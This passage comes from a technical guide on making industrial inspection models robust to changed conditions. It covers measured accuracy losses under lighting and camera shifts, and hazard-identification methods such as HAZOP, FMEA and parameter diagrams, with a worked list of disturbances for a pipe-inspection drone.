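| Replaced camera | Different colours, noise and sharpness | Unchanged | Changes if the scale of the picture changes |
| Unknown type of defect | New patterns, some of them faint | A class with no training examples | Changes if engineers used to regard the mark as harmless |

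A change in image scale is easy to overlook. Suppose a plant rejects scratches longer than 0.5 mm and each pixel covers 0.1 mm. A scratch five pixels long is just acceptable. If each pixel of a new camera covers 0.12 mm, a five-pixel scratch is 0.6 mm long, and the part should be rejected.

A change in the share of defective parts can do harm while barely changing a model's accuracy. For example, a model might miss 20% of defects and raise false alarms on 3% of good parts. If a new supplier raises the share of defective parts from 1% to 5%, accuracy drops only from 96.8% to 96.2%. But the share of defective parts among those the model passes rises from 0.2% to 1.1%, so customers receive about five times as many bad parts.

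Changed inputs are the easiest of the three to notice, because a team can compare new images with old ones without knowing the correct labels. A change in meaning may not alter the images at all, so someone has to relabel recent inputs to find it, or operations staff have to tell the model's owner that the specification, product or process phase has changed.

New defect types are likely on a real production line. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* notes that most recent datasets contain four or five defect types, while production can have more than 20. A model that sorts defects into known types has to assign a new defect to one of them. An anomaly detector can still catch a new defect if the defect looks abnormal enough. On VAD, a production dataset with more than 20 defect types, the detector PatchCore reached an AUROC of 88.0%. When its threshold was set to miss 2% of the defective parts, it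 passed only 16.5% of the good ones. VAD is difficult in other ways, so the variety of defects explains only part of this poor performance.

### Hard cases for the two classes

Imagining a perfect sensor sorts most noise candidates into measurement noise and out-of-environment inputs, but some resist.

A thin film of oil on the lens blurs the picture. This is measurement noise, because a perfect camera would have no film. A splash of oil over half the lens has the same cause, but the picture no longer shows the part. No filter can restore it, so the system has to reject the picture, as it would with snow. Kaakai and colleagues list blur among the possible environmental parameters for optical sensors. A team that sets a limit on blur can treat the thin film as noise inside the operating environment and the splash as noise outside it.

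Whether an ageing lamp causes measurement noise or an out-of-environment input depends on whether the lamp counts as part of the measuring equipment. At a fixed inspection station, the lamp exists only to make the measurement, so it makes more sense to treat it as part of the sensor and its dimming as measurement noise, even though a perfect camera would also record the dimmer scene. For the drone, the light comes from the sun and belongs to the environment. The team should write down which parts belong to the measuring equipment, because otherwise two engineers may classify the same problem differently.

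A drifting sensor can make a normal input look out of range or an out-of-range input look normal. Suppose the expected operating environment and a thermometer's calibration both cover 0 to 150 °C. If the process is at 148 °C and the thermometer reads 4 °C too high, the reading is 152 °C, and a range check wrongly reports that the process has left the environment. If the process is at 153 °C and the thermometer reads 4 °C too low, the reading is 149 °C, and measurement noise hides the fact that the process has left the environment.

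A disturbance can therefore belong to both classes, since one describes where it comes from and the other whether conditions are still within the written limits. A useful list has a column for each.

The alternative is to sort candidates by their effect on the data. Dusk, a dim lamp and darker paint all produce a darker picture, so one set of darkened test pictures gives a first idea of the harm from all three. Sorting by effect saves testing, but it obscures the remedies, which are a flight rule for dusk, a new lamp for the dim one and new training pictures for the darker paint. It can also group cases that call for different answers. A patch darkened by shadow is harmless, while one darkened by overheating may be the fault the plant is looking for.

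It makes sense to list unexpected inputs by cause before development, and to group them by effect once there is something to test. Before development, a team has no model and often no data to show effects, but it can walk round the plant and write down causes. Sorting by cause also shows who has to act.

### Measured losses under changed conditions

Photographing the same objects under two conditions is the cleanest way to measure the effect of the change. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 8,000 images of eight inspection tasks, including transparent objects and extremely small defects. The test images include lighting that the training data may lack. *SuperAD* (2025) lists at least four lighting conditions per scene: regular, underexposed, overexposed and with additional light sources. MVTec, the software company that distributes the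 dataset, keeps two test sets of the same scenes, one in regular light and one in varied light, so a difference between a model's scores on the two sets comes from the lighting.

The usual measure on this dataset is AU-PRO. It averages the share of each defect's area that a detector marks correctly, as the detector's threshold varies up to a limit on falsely marked pixels. *SuperAD* reports that, with the limit at 5%, the MSFlow detector's score fell by 51.1% in varied light.

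Other losses were much smaller. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compares two versions of a detector, which differ in a setting called M, under three changed lighting conditions. The table gives the change from regular light in percentage points.

| Lighting condition | AUROC, M = 1 | AUROC, M = 6 | AU-PRO, M = 1 | AU-PRO, M = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift 1 | −5.1 | −1.7 | −4.3 | −9.3 |
| Shift 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −3.4 |
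| Shift 3 | −6.7 | −2.5 | −1.4 | −5.9 |

The version with M = 6 is better at still recognising that a part is defective, while the version with M = 1 is better at still locating the defect. A plant that only sorts parts would therefore choose M = 6, and one that sends a repair robot to the defect would choose M = 1. Each figure comes from a single training run and 4 to 12 normal pictures per product and condition, so the pattern across the rows is more reliable than any one figure.

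Comparisons between datasets are weaker evidence. PatchCore's AU-PRO (30% limit) is 92.7% on the older MVTec AD and 53.8% on MVTec AD 2, but *SPARC* (2026) cautions that such a gap reflects harder products and different defects as well as changed conditions.

Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer (2025), in *Robust AD*, changed one real condition at a time for metal parts, circuit boards and piles of bags. Their circuit board results include AUROC figures for three detectors.

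| Condition | PatchCore | RD4AD | PaDiM |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 96.3% | 99.7% | 99.99% |
| Light at other times of day | 73.9% | 57.4% | 10.4% |
| The same, with automatic white balance | 81.6% | 66.6% | 7.0% |
| Slightly rotated | 68.5% | 54.7% | 31.8% |
| Slightly moved | 67.2% | 48.0% | 40.9% |
| Shadows | 46.7% | 70.6% | 60.7% |

PatchCore had the lowest score of the three under training conditions and the highest under four of the five changes. On the metal parts, different lighting raised its AUROC from 87.9% to 96.6%, and the other detectors also improved. The new light may have made the dents and chips easier to see.

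A figure of 7.0% is far worse than guessing and means that PaDiM nearly always gave good boards a higher anomaly score than faulty ones. This may be because the good and faulty boards in this test were lit slightly differently, but a uniform change in lighting can also cause such a reversal.

The best detector can change with the imaging set-up, even for the same kind of product. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026) tested detectors on photographs of shiny metal parts with microscopic scratches, taken under three capture profiles. EfficientAD was best on two of the profiles, PatchCore on the third, and Dinomaly on all the photographs together.

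Plants seldom face only one change at a time. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 competition in which 143 teams registered to make robot perception cope with larger changes. In one track, teams had to detect objects with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, after the scanners were moved to new positions on the vehicle. The organisers' baseline reached a mean average precision of 60.5%, and the best entry reached 78.4%. Another track transferred a detector from cars to drones and four-legged robots, which changes the height, viewing angle, motion and scanning pattern together. The baseline in that track reached 45.1%, and the best entry reached 58.5%.

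In a third track, language models answered questions about traffic scenes in degraded pictures. The winning model correctly answered every question about the degradation itself in the final phase, but its average over all questions was only 60.4%. Recognising a bad picture is evidently much easier than judging what it shows. None of the data comes from factories, and the results do not include the same systems' scores without the changes, so they show how much performance specialised work can recover, but not how much the changes reduced performance in the first place.

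### Why the normal test score does not predict the loss

A standard test score measures how well a model separates good from defective parts under one set of conditions. How much performance drops under new conditions depends on how the model's outputs change for both groups, and test images taken under the original conditions don't contain that information.

Suppose a detector reduces each picture to one number. Good parts scatter around 0 and defective parts around 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The anomaly score is the distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 96.7%. If a new lamp lowers every number by 3, good parts lie around −3 and defective parts around 0. The detector then scores defective parts as more normal than good ones, and the AUROC drops to 3.3%. If the lamp instead raises every number by 3, good parts lie around 3 and defective parts around 6, and the AUROC rises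 to 98.3%. The AUROC measured under the original lamp is 96.7% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

The groups remain equally well separated in both cases. If the detector measured the distance from the new average of good parts, its AUROC would return to 96.7%. But if the light varies from picture to picture and adds random movement with a standard deviation of 2, even the best possible score based on these numbers reaches only 82.9%, compared with 98.3% in steady light.

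Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *Renormaly*, use this distinction to split the loss into parts. Some of it is lost information, which no detector working from the same image features can recover. Another part comes from an outdated reference, meaning that the detector still compares new pictures with good parts from the old set-up. A remainder reflects changes in how well the detector uses the information it has. To estimate the part due to the reference, they define the recovered fraction

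φ = (*A*_ref − *A*_new) / (*A*_old − *A*_new),

where *A*_old and *A*_new are the AUROC before and after the change, and *A*_ref is the AUROC after the change with an updated reference.

The measurements cover the conditions from *Robust AD* in which a detector lost at least 5 points. The detectors used four different pretrained image networks, and their average losses ranged from 19.9 to 45.2 points. Updating the reference with 16 good pictures from the new set-up recovered a median of 93% to 99% of the loss. For comparison, the original reference also received 16 extra pictures, so the gain does not come from having more data.

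Plants that can collect a few verified pictures after each change can use them to improve detection, but the gain varies between datasets. Four new pictures raised PatchCore's average AUROC from 70.8% to 84.8% on the *Robust AD* data, but only from 71.1% to 73.1% on aero-engine blades photographed with changed backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints. The blade pictures come from *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (2023), which introduced them because earlier inspection datasets had no such difference between training and test conditions.

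Rankings on a standard benchmark cannot replace such a test. Of six established detectors that Cao and colleagues compared, ADShift had the lowest AUROC on MVTec AD, 97.0%, but the second highest on the blades, 74.7%. Dinomaly came first on both, with 99.7% and 79.5%, but third on the *Robust AD* data. In Efe and Temizel's test, CSAD beat their classifier on unchanged pictures but scored far lower on darkened and shrunken ones.

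### Deriving the operating environment from data

Limits set by experts also have weaknesses. Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022), in *Setting AI in context*, interviewed 13 people who work on automated driving, mostly at suppliers and carmakers. All said that there was no standard format for an operating environment. The study also found that assumptions often went undocumented and that function developers had little part in defining the conditions. The order of work differed too. One interviewee derived the environment from the intended uses, while another started with a rough environment and adjusted it and the uses until they matched. Most interviewees wanted a further description of the conditions in which a system performs worse but is still safe.

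Christensen and colleagues propose computing the environment from recorded operating conditions. Each recorded condition becomes an anchor, surrounded by a bell-shaped zone of similar conditions. A new condition *x* belongs to the zone of anchor *i* to the degree

αᵢ(*x*) = exp( −½ Σⱼ ((*x*ⱼ − *a*ᵢⱼ) / *h*ᵢⱼ)² ),

where *a*ᵢⱼ is the anchor's value for parameter *j* and *h*ᵢⱼ is the width of the zone in that direction. The widths come from the distances to neighbouring anchors. The overall degree of membership is

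α(*x*) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(*x*)),

and *x* counts as inside if α(*x*) reaches a threshold. The team sets the threshold with recorded conditions that it held back, by choosing what share of such valid conditions it is willing to exclude by mistake.

Suppose a mixing tank has run at 50% and 70% load, and the zone around each load has a width of 10 percentage points. A load of 60% is one width from both, so each zone contributes 0.61 and the overall membership is 1 − 0.39² = 0.85. At 85% load, the membership is 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, the 60% load is inside the expected operating environment and the 85% load is outside it.

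The method can also use conditions known to be unacceptable. If the tank shakes badly at 60% load, the team marks that load as outside. The algorithm then repeatedly narrows whichever zone contributes most to the membership at that point, until the membership falls below a set limit. A range from 50% to 70% could not express such a gap, nor could a convex hull (the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data). The result does not depend on the order of the data, so an auditor can reproduce it, which matters for certification.

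For the relations between parameters, this is a real advantage over expert limits. A plant's logs may show that high flow never occurs together with low temperature, even if nobody has ever written that down. But the approach has gaps where a factory needs help most:

- The logs contain only the attributes that somebody chose to record. If pipe material is missing, no calculation will reveal that stainless steel is different.
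- A condition that has not occurred yet looks the same as a forbidden one. A log from April to September would put frost outside the environment, even if the plant has to run in January.
- A fault that went unnoticed for months becomes part of the permitted conditions, unless an engineer removes it.
- The parameters have to be continuous numbers, so a product code or a type of paint needs separate treatment.

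Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and one aviation case, so its performance in factories is unknown. Deriving the operating environment from training data also removes the useful distinction between conditions outside the environment and conditions missing from the data. If nobody photographed wet pipes, for example, they count as outside the environment, even though the owner may still need them inspected.

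Before development there are often no logs from the future set-up, so experts have to write the first definition of the expected operating environment. The region derived from data is more useful later, as a check on the experts' definition. If the definition allows a condition that is missing from the data, the team has to collect data for it or stop promising that the system will work in that condition. When a condition that the experts excluded appears in the data, either their limit is wrong or the plant has been running outside it.

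## How to list noise candidates before development

Quality and safety engineers have several methods for finding noise candidates before there is a model to test. Some start from the parts of the equipment and others from site conditions or the intended use, so each tends to miss candidates that another would find.

### Who takes part and what they read first

Model developers cannot write the list alone, because most of the causes lie in the plant. For the pipe drone, the pilot knows where the wind swirls between the columns, and the operators know when steam escapes. The maintenance engineer who judges corrosion knows which stains look like rust. A camera engineer and a developer can explain how an image changes between the lens and the model. Someone from purchasing or planning should also help, because they know which paint, products and cameras the plant will use next year.

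It helps if everyone writes a list alone before the group meets, since the most senior person's worries otherwise tend to dominate. Separate lists also show how much people agree, which later helps in estimating what they have all missed.

Several kinds of records are worth reading before the meeting:

- Maintenance logs show which parts wear, get dirty or come loose, and how often.
- Alarm histories show which sensors stick, jump or drop out, and in which operating states.
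- Weather records and shift notes show how often rain, frost, start-ups and unusual operations occur.
- Rejected images show what the camera does on a bad day.

Rejected images are easily lost, because people usually keep the sharp pictures and delete the rest. If a contractor took 4,000 pictures last year and delivered 3,600, the other 400 may be the best available sample of real disturbances, so the team should ask for them before somebody deletes them. Records cover only past events that somebody noticed, so they contain nothing about a camera that the plant has not bought yet.

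### Noise factors and the parameter diagram

The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi, who developed methods of robust product design from the 1950s on, called an influence a "noise factor" if it makes a product's performance vary and is impossible or too expensive for the designer to control. The parameter diagram, a one-page form common in the car industry, applies this idea to a whole system. The team draws a box for the system, with the input on the left and the intended output on the right, then adds the settings it can choose, the noise factors and the unwanted outputs. For a perception model, the unwanted outputs are misses and false alarms.

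The noise factors usually go into five groups. The table gives examples for the pipe drone and for the vibration sensors on the agitator.

| Group | Question | Pipe drone | Agitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part variation | How do two new units of the same type differ? | Two cameras render brown differently | Two sensors differ in gain |
| Wear | What changes over months and years? | The lens cover gets scratched | A sensor mounting works loose |
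| Use | What do people do that the designers did not expect? | The pilot flies faster to save battery | Operators run the tank half full |
| Surroundings | What changes around the system? | Low sun, rain, salt haze | Cold oil on a winter morning |
| Neighbouring equipment | What do nearby machines do to it? | Rusty water drips from a support above | A pump shakes the same frame |

A design choice can determine whether something is a setting or a noise factor. For example, exposure time is a setting if the team fixes it. If the camera sets it automatically, it is a noise factor because it varies with whatever else is in the picture, so a bright sky behind the pipe can leave the pipe too dark.

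A team can fill in the form in an afternoon, and the groups for part variation and neighbouring equipment help it find causes that a list of weather and operating states would omit. But the form doesn't divide the system into internal steps, so a fault in one of them, such as image compression, is easy to overlook. It also has no prompt for the direction or size of a change, so "light" may get one entry even though too much light and too little do different kinds of harm.

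### Guide words and CV-HAZOP

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) deals with direction and size explicitly. The method comes from the chemical industry, so many plant engineers already know it. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) is an international guide to applying it. A team of experts divides the system into parts and lists the parameters that describe each part, such as the intensity of a lamp. The team then combines every parameter with each of a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For each combination, they ask what it could mean in practice, what would follow and whether this would do harm.

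In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) applied the method to computer vision. They chose it over other risk analyses because it works when little is known about a system and because the guide words stimulate ideas. They divided the path from light source to algorithm into seven places: the light sources, the medium the light crosses, single objects, several objects together, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. To the seven standard guide words they added ten for space and time, such as "close", "spatial periodic" and "faster". At least three of them analysed each place, and they then compared their results.

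The table shows some of the entries. The entry for the number of light sources comes from *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, an annotated copy of the list.

| Place and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light sources, number | More | More light sources than expected | Too few shadows for algorithms that use them |
| Object, reflectance | As well as | A surface is both shiny and dull | Glare distorts recognition |
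| Several objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The algorithm takes a mirrored scene for a real one |
| Several objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects form a regular pattern | The algorithm confuses one object with another |
| Optics, aperture | Where else | Reflections inside the lens appear in the image | The algorithm takes them for an object |
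| Electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | Details disappear |

In a plant, some of these have direct counterparts that few people would think of without a prompt. Polished metal cladding can reflect a rusty pipe beside it and cause a false alarm. In a rack of identical parallel pipes, the system may find the rust but assign it to the wrong pipe.

The 52 parameters and 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. Some had no meaning and others had several, and the final list has 947 entries. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, the work took nine experts a year. An inspection team doesn't need to repeat it, because the list is free to use. Reviewing the list takes about 16 hours at one minute per entry. The team can then spend its own HAZOP sessions on problems specific to its plant.

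Zendel and colleagues tried the list on stereo vision, which estimates distances from two camera images. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant and 552 not applicable. The other 106 could not be checked from the test images alone. The experts then searched three widely used test datasets for the relevant hazards and found 34, 57 and 76 of them. These counts add up to 167, so at least 122 of the 289 hazards were missing from all three datasets. Many of the missing hazards involved several light sources, the medium or the sensor.

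They also tested whether the hazards increased errors. In the image areas that the experts had marked, the error rates of six stereo algorithms were 1.05 to 2.23 times those for whole images, and about 1.6 times on average. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had roughly the same error rate as whole images, so the size of the areas does not explain the difference. One dataset had measured distances for fewer than half of its pixels, which makes its results less reliable. The test supports the list as a way to find difficult areas, but it covers only hazards that occur in those datasets, none of which shows factory inspection.

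CV-HAZOP covers only cameras, but the guide words also work for signals. Applied to the agitator's vibration sensors, they give entries such as these:

- "No": a cable breaks and the channel reads zero.
- "As well as": hum from a motor drive is added to the vibration.
- "Part of": one of a sensor's three axes is missing.
- "Reverse": a technician mounts the sensor upside down, so the sign flips.
- "Other than": a technician swaps two cables, so the bearing's readings arrive as the gear's.
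- "Late": the bearing's readings lag behind the gear's.

Swapped cables are especially awkward for a model that compares the bearing with the gear, because each reading on its own looks normal.

The method covers only the parameters the team lists. If nobody lists insulation as a property of the pipe, applying the guide words will not reveal problems with it. The team also examines one deviation at a time, so it can miss harm that arises only when two occur together. The work is tiring, so short sessions are better than one long one.

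### Failure modes of the sensor chain

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the equipment. The team diagrams the steps from the scene to the decision and asks how each could fail, why, what would then reach the model, and who or what would detect the failure. Here is part of an FMEA for the drone.

| Link | Failure mode | Cause | What reaches the model | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
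| Camera mount | Points 2 degrees too high | Worn bearing | A view shifted by 10 cm at a distance of 3 m | Nobody, while most of the pipe is still in view |
| Autofocus | Focuses on a railing | The railing is nearer than the pipe | A sharp railing and a soft pipe | The pilot, if watching the screen |
| Position record | Jumps to the next row of pipes | Weak satellite signal under steel | A good picture with the wrong pipe number | The engineer who finds no rust on site |
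| Radio link | Compresses pictures heavily | Long distance to the receiver | Broken rust lines and visible block edges | Nobody |
| Resizing software | Squeezes pictures into a square | An update changes a default setting | Rust patches of the wrong shape | Nobody |

The last column is the method's main advantage here. If nobody would notice a failure, the team has to prevent it or build a way to detect it. FMEA usually also includes scores for severity, frequency and ease of detection, which help rank the candidates later.

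FMEA can miss problems that occur when nothing is broken. Low sun would not appear in the table, because the lens and sensor still work as designed when the sun blinds the camera. Guidance on *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* from the University of York says that FMEA, brainstorming and checklists have not proved particularly effective for autonomous driving, mainly because of the number and variety of situations. This matters less for a camera above a conveyor, which views the same scene all day. An outdoor drone faces more variety than the conveyor camera but less than a self-driving car.

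In fault tree analysis, the team works backwards from an unwanted event. For the drone, this could be "a corroded pipe goes uninspected". This could happen because no picture of the corroded spot exists, the picture doesn't show the corrosion, the model misjudges it, or the model's warning never reaches an engineer. The team breaks down each branch until it reaches causes it can act on. This is a good way to find causes of misses, but each unwanted event needs its own tree, and teams may forget to draw one for false alarms. At its strictest level of requirements, the Liaison Council makes an engineering risk analysis mandatory, with fault trees and STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis) as examples. In STPA, the team examines the commands in a system and identifies when giving or withholding each one would be dangerous.

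### Triggering conditions when nothing is broken

Car makers have a separate standard for danger that arises even when every part works. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) covers the "safety of the intended functionality". Developers who follow it look for triggering conditions, which ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes as specific conditions in a driving scenario that cause the system to react and may lead to a hazardous event. They start from the system's specification and its operating environment. The standard has separate headings for planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It also lists scenario factors to consider, though *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2021) notes that this list is not exhaustive.

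A plant team can look for noise candidates in two ways. One is to start with a likely weakness of the model and look for conditions that would expose it. If the model will probably rely on brown colour to find rust, the team can list other things in the plant that are brown, such as primer, dried mud and rusty drips, as well as grey paint, which can look brown at sunset. The other way is to start with a condition and trace its effects through the system. For example, on a clear winter afternoon, low sun reflects off glossy paint, saturates the sensor and hides the rust in a white patch. Recording the source, the step it affects and the result keeps each entry specific enough to test.

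The heading for misuse is worth copying because it covers problems that are easy to foresee but are not equipment faults. For example, a pilot may fly at dusk to finish a round, or an engineer may feed the model a phone picture of a tank.

*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) starts from concrete scenarios for a ground camera that detects intruding drones. In one scenario, a drone 50 cm wide approaches from 450 metres away at 2 pm on a clear winter day, with the sun in the picture. The team derived general limits from these scenarios, such as operation between 6 am and 10 pm, and then translated the limits into image properties, including the drone's size and position in pixels.

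The translation exposed a gap in their data. Intruders could appear anywhere in the picture, but 70% of the objects in the existing images were in a narrow area at the centre. Belcaid and colleagues corrected this by generating images with objects in other positions. They also decided which unusual cases to keep. Training and testing must cover a drone painted green to blend in with grass, but distant aeroplanes, which look like drones, could be excluded by not installing the system near airports.

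Triggering conditions are hard to list mainly because the model does not exist yet, so nobody knows its weaknesses. The team has to guess those weaknesses from similar models or a quick trial, and a wrong guess leads them to look for the wrong conditions.

### From the intended use to attributes and risky cases

AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023) starts from what the model is for. The team lists the attributes of possible inputs and the values that each can take. It then decides which attributes to manage explicitly and which to leave to the training data. AIST describes eight kinds of attribute, and these five show the range:

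- differences that change the right answer, such as defective or sound;
- differences that the specification names, such as kinds of obstacle that a car must avoid;
- conditions likely to lower performance, such as weather, backlight or speed;
- differences that leave the right answer unchanged but may look like separate things to the model, such as horizontal and vertical traffic lights;
- variation that people can't put into words but can sample at random, such as all the ways of writing an 8.

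The first three kinds usually belong on the explicit list. AIST considers it often reasonable to let the training data cover variation such as differences in handwriting.

The right level of detail is a compromise. If the team overlooks a situation at this stage, it has few chances to notice before the final system test or actual operation. But if it could describe every situation down to the smallest difference, it could write an ordinary program instead of using machine learning.

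The next step is to remove impossible combinations. In AIST's example, the team can delete snow in a Tokyo summer but must keep snow lying on the ground in winter, even though it is very rare. Without this distinction, nobody can tell later whether a gap in the data is acceptable.

AIST recommends four sources for the risky cases: existing hazard lists (such as NASA's, which has 26 general items), analyses of earlier or similar systems, brainstorming with users, and odd cases from a first trial. It admits that measuring how well a team has identified the risks is difficult, and that only human experts can check the result.

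AIST's reference guide applies the procedure to its metal-casting example and arrives at the following attributes.

| Attribute | Values | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Defective, free of defects | – |
| Brightness | Strong, medium, weak | 0 to 1 |
| Contrast | Strong, medium, weak | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Exposure | Strong, medium, weak | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Dividing each of the three ranges into ten gives 30 cases for single attributes, 300 for pairs and 1,000 for all three together. AIST calls some of these cases unsound, meaning that they should not exist in real inspection, such as a completely dark picture or a very dark picture with strong contrast. High-risk cases do occur and can cause harm. AIST's example is blowholes, small cavities that it describes as hardly detectable by visual inspection. AIST excludes them from the model's task, so a factory would need another way to find them.

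The example has weaknesses as a list of noise candidates. Brightness, contrast and exposure are effects, and the table doesn't identify whether a dim lamp, a short exposure or a darker alloy causes them. The ranges describe existing pictures, so they don't show what a different lamp or camera might produce. A completely dark picture may be unsound as a picture of a casting, but a failed lamp will produce one, and the system should reject it. Dust is missing from the table because AIST assumes that the pictures are free of it. In a foundry, that assumption depends on cleaning, so the list should name the person who does it.

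### Questions from the plant checklist

The Liaison Council's checklist contains further questions that bear on particular candidates, beyond its general request for noise candidates:

- **Weather.** Do the data include the effects of disturbances such as weather? For predicting the wall thickness of pipes, the council adds salt in the air, which depends on the wind direction and the distance from the sea.
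- **Unsteady operation.** How will the team handle data from start-up? Do the data cover a wide range of operating states, given that a chemical plant changes constantly? Will they change after maintenance or a switch to other equipment?
- **Blurred images.** What will the team do about blur caused by the surroundings or by drone photography?
- **Product changes.** Can the team collect data for the whole range of products and ingredients? Plants that often add new products need to pay special attention to the model's stability.

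The council also warns that for an insulated pipe, the model's output reflects the condition of the insulation, not the pipe. If the team fills gaps with simulated data, it should check that the simulator includes changes in the surroundings.

Many checklist questions begin with "Did you consider", so a busy team can answer yes and write nothing down. It helps to rephrase them so that the answer must be a number or a date. "Did you consider blur?" could become "How many pixels of blur did last year's worst usable picture have?" Checklists also contain only what their writers thought of, so it is better for the team to make its own list first.

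### A worked list for the pipe drone

The team now merges entries that describe the same cause and fills in one row for each cause. The table below is an illustration. The Liaison Council mentions blur, sunlight, snow, anti-rust paint and insulation, but the ranges are assumptions for an imaginary plant. At this plant, one pixel spans 1 millimetre of pipe at a distance of 3 metres, and the existing pictures show only dry, clean pipes in the usual grey paint. "Cover" means that the team includes the condition in the training data.

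| Candidate and cause | Class | Plausible range | How to reproduce it | Expected effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur from gusts | Measurement noise | Smear of 0.5 to 5 pixels | Fly past a test pipe at set speeds | Small rust spots fade: misses | Cover up to 2 pixels; detect and retake beyond that |
| Grain in the shade of a pipe rack | Measurement noise | 400 to 20,000 electrons per pixel | Photograph the pipe through grey filters | Texture is lost or imitated: both errors | Cover |
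| Oil and dust on the lens | Measurement noise | 0 to 40 flights since cleaning | Smear plant dust on a clear filter | Contrast falls: misses | Exclude by rule: clean at least every ten flights |
| Heavy compression by the radio link | Measurement noise | JPEG quality 40 to 95 | Save pictures again at lower quality | Thin rust lines break up: misses | Exclude by rule: store pictures on the drone |
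| Wrong aim from a worn camera mount | Measurement noise | Up to 2 degrees | Turn the mount on purpose | Part of the pipe is not photographed: misses | Detect: check that neighbouring pictures overlap |
| Direct sun on glossy paint | Out-of-environment | 50,000 to 100,000 lux | Photograph one pipe every hour on a clear day | White patches hide rust: misses | Exclude by rule: fly when the pipe is in shade |
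| Rain on the pipe | Out-of-distribution | Damp to running water | Hose down part of a test pipe | Rust darkens and paint shines: both errors | Cover |
| Snow or ice | Out-of-environment | 10% to 100% of the surface | Photograph pipes in winter | The surface is hidden: misses | Exclude by rule: send inspectors |
| Brown anti-rust primer | Out-of-distribution | Every brown on the plant's paint list | Paint sample pipes with and without rust | Primer looks like rust: false alarms | Cover |
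| Insulation around the pipe | Out-of-environment | Part or all of a line | Photograph insulated lines | The model judges the jacket: misses | Exclude by rule: skip lines that the pipe register lists as insulated |
| Rusty water from a support above | Out-of-distribution | Streaks on 1% to 20% of the surface | Photograph stained pipes before and after washing | A sound pipe looks rusty: false alarms | Cover |
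| Steam from a vent | Out-of-environment | Thin haze to solid white | Photograph pipes near a working vent | Haze hides rust: misses | Detect: refuse pictures with low contrast |

The range for blur is the one calculated earlier for a drone drifting at half a metre per second. The range for grain follows from the light levels allowed in the operating environment, which run from 1,000 to 50,000 lux, a factor of 50. With a fixed exposure, a pixel that collects 20,000 electrons in the brightest allowed light collects 400 in the dimmest.

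How the team handles each condition depends on whether rust is still visible in the image and, if not, whether people can foresee the condition. Rust is visible on a wet pipe, and the plant needs inspections in the rain, so the team includes rain in the training data. Snow hides the surface, so training can't help, but people can see snow before a flight, and a rule against flying when there is snow is enough. Steam also hides the surface, but nobody can predict every puff from a vent, so the system has to detect it.

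Drawing up the list also changes the definition of the operating environment. The earlier limits for this drone covered light, weather, distance, material and the lens, but not insulation or steam, so the team has to add both. Someone must be responsible for each exclusion. Skipping insulated lines, for example, works only if somebody updates the pipe register whenever a contractor insulates a pipe.

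Ten of the twelve candidates can cause misses, and nobody looks at the pictures that the model passes. The team should therefore make sure its test pictures include enough corroded pipes under each condition, even though corroded pipes are harder to find than sound ones.

### How much the methods find

Few studies seem to have measured how many candidates different methods or teams find, and none of the works above compares methods on an industrial perception model. CV-HAZOP found that existing datasets lacked most of the hazards on its list, but its figures don't show how many hazards the list itself missed.

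The nearest evidence is an experiment by Törner and colleagues on an electronic steering-column lock for vehicles, cited in *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues, 2020). Early in development, applying general failure modes to the whole system was a more efficient way to find hazards than applying general low-level hazards to its components. The lock is one small product without a perception model, so this result only weakly supports starting with the whole system.

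The number of entries is a poor measure of how complete a list is. Graubohm and colleagues describe one analysis that identified 15 hazards for an autonomous vessel and another that detailed 19 for a self-driving car. A third, for an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks, generated more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios by combining every malfunction with every situation. Many of these scenarios led to the same hazard. For example, a car may drift into the opposite lane because of poor lane detection, a wrong steering signal or a damaged wheel, and this method counts each cause separately.

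Graubohm and colleagues avoid the duplication by starting from what an observer would see, such as a missing or unwanted change of direction. Combining 30 malfunctions with 40 situations gives 1,200 scenarios, but combining six visible deviations with the same situations gives only 240. Their method groups hazards by effect, and for noise candidates this is more useful for planning tests than for making the list.

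Without better evidence, it makes sense to combine methods with different starting points. For a fixed inspection station, a parameter diagram and an FMEA of the sensor chain may be enough. A drone or other outdoor system also needs guide words and a search for triggering conditions, because many disturbances occur while all the equipment is working properly.

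## Testing a model against the listed candidates

The drone team has listed twelve candidates and trained a first model. Rules and checks outside the model handle six of the candidates. The model has to handle the other six: blur, grain in dim light, rain, brown primer, rusty streaks and the dirt that collects on the lens over up to ten flights.

### Ranking by likelihood and harm

The ISO/IEC specification *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) recommends choosing and ordering tests by risk. A plant can use the Liaison Council's severity classes to rate the potential harm.

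| Class | Injury | Direct damage |
|---|---|---|
| I | Death, disabling injury or many serious injuries | 100 million yen or more |
| II | Injuries that need medical attention | 10 million yen or more |
| III | Scratches | Less than 10 million yen |
| IV | None | Insignificant |

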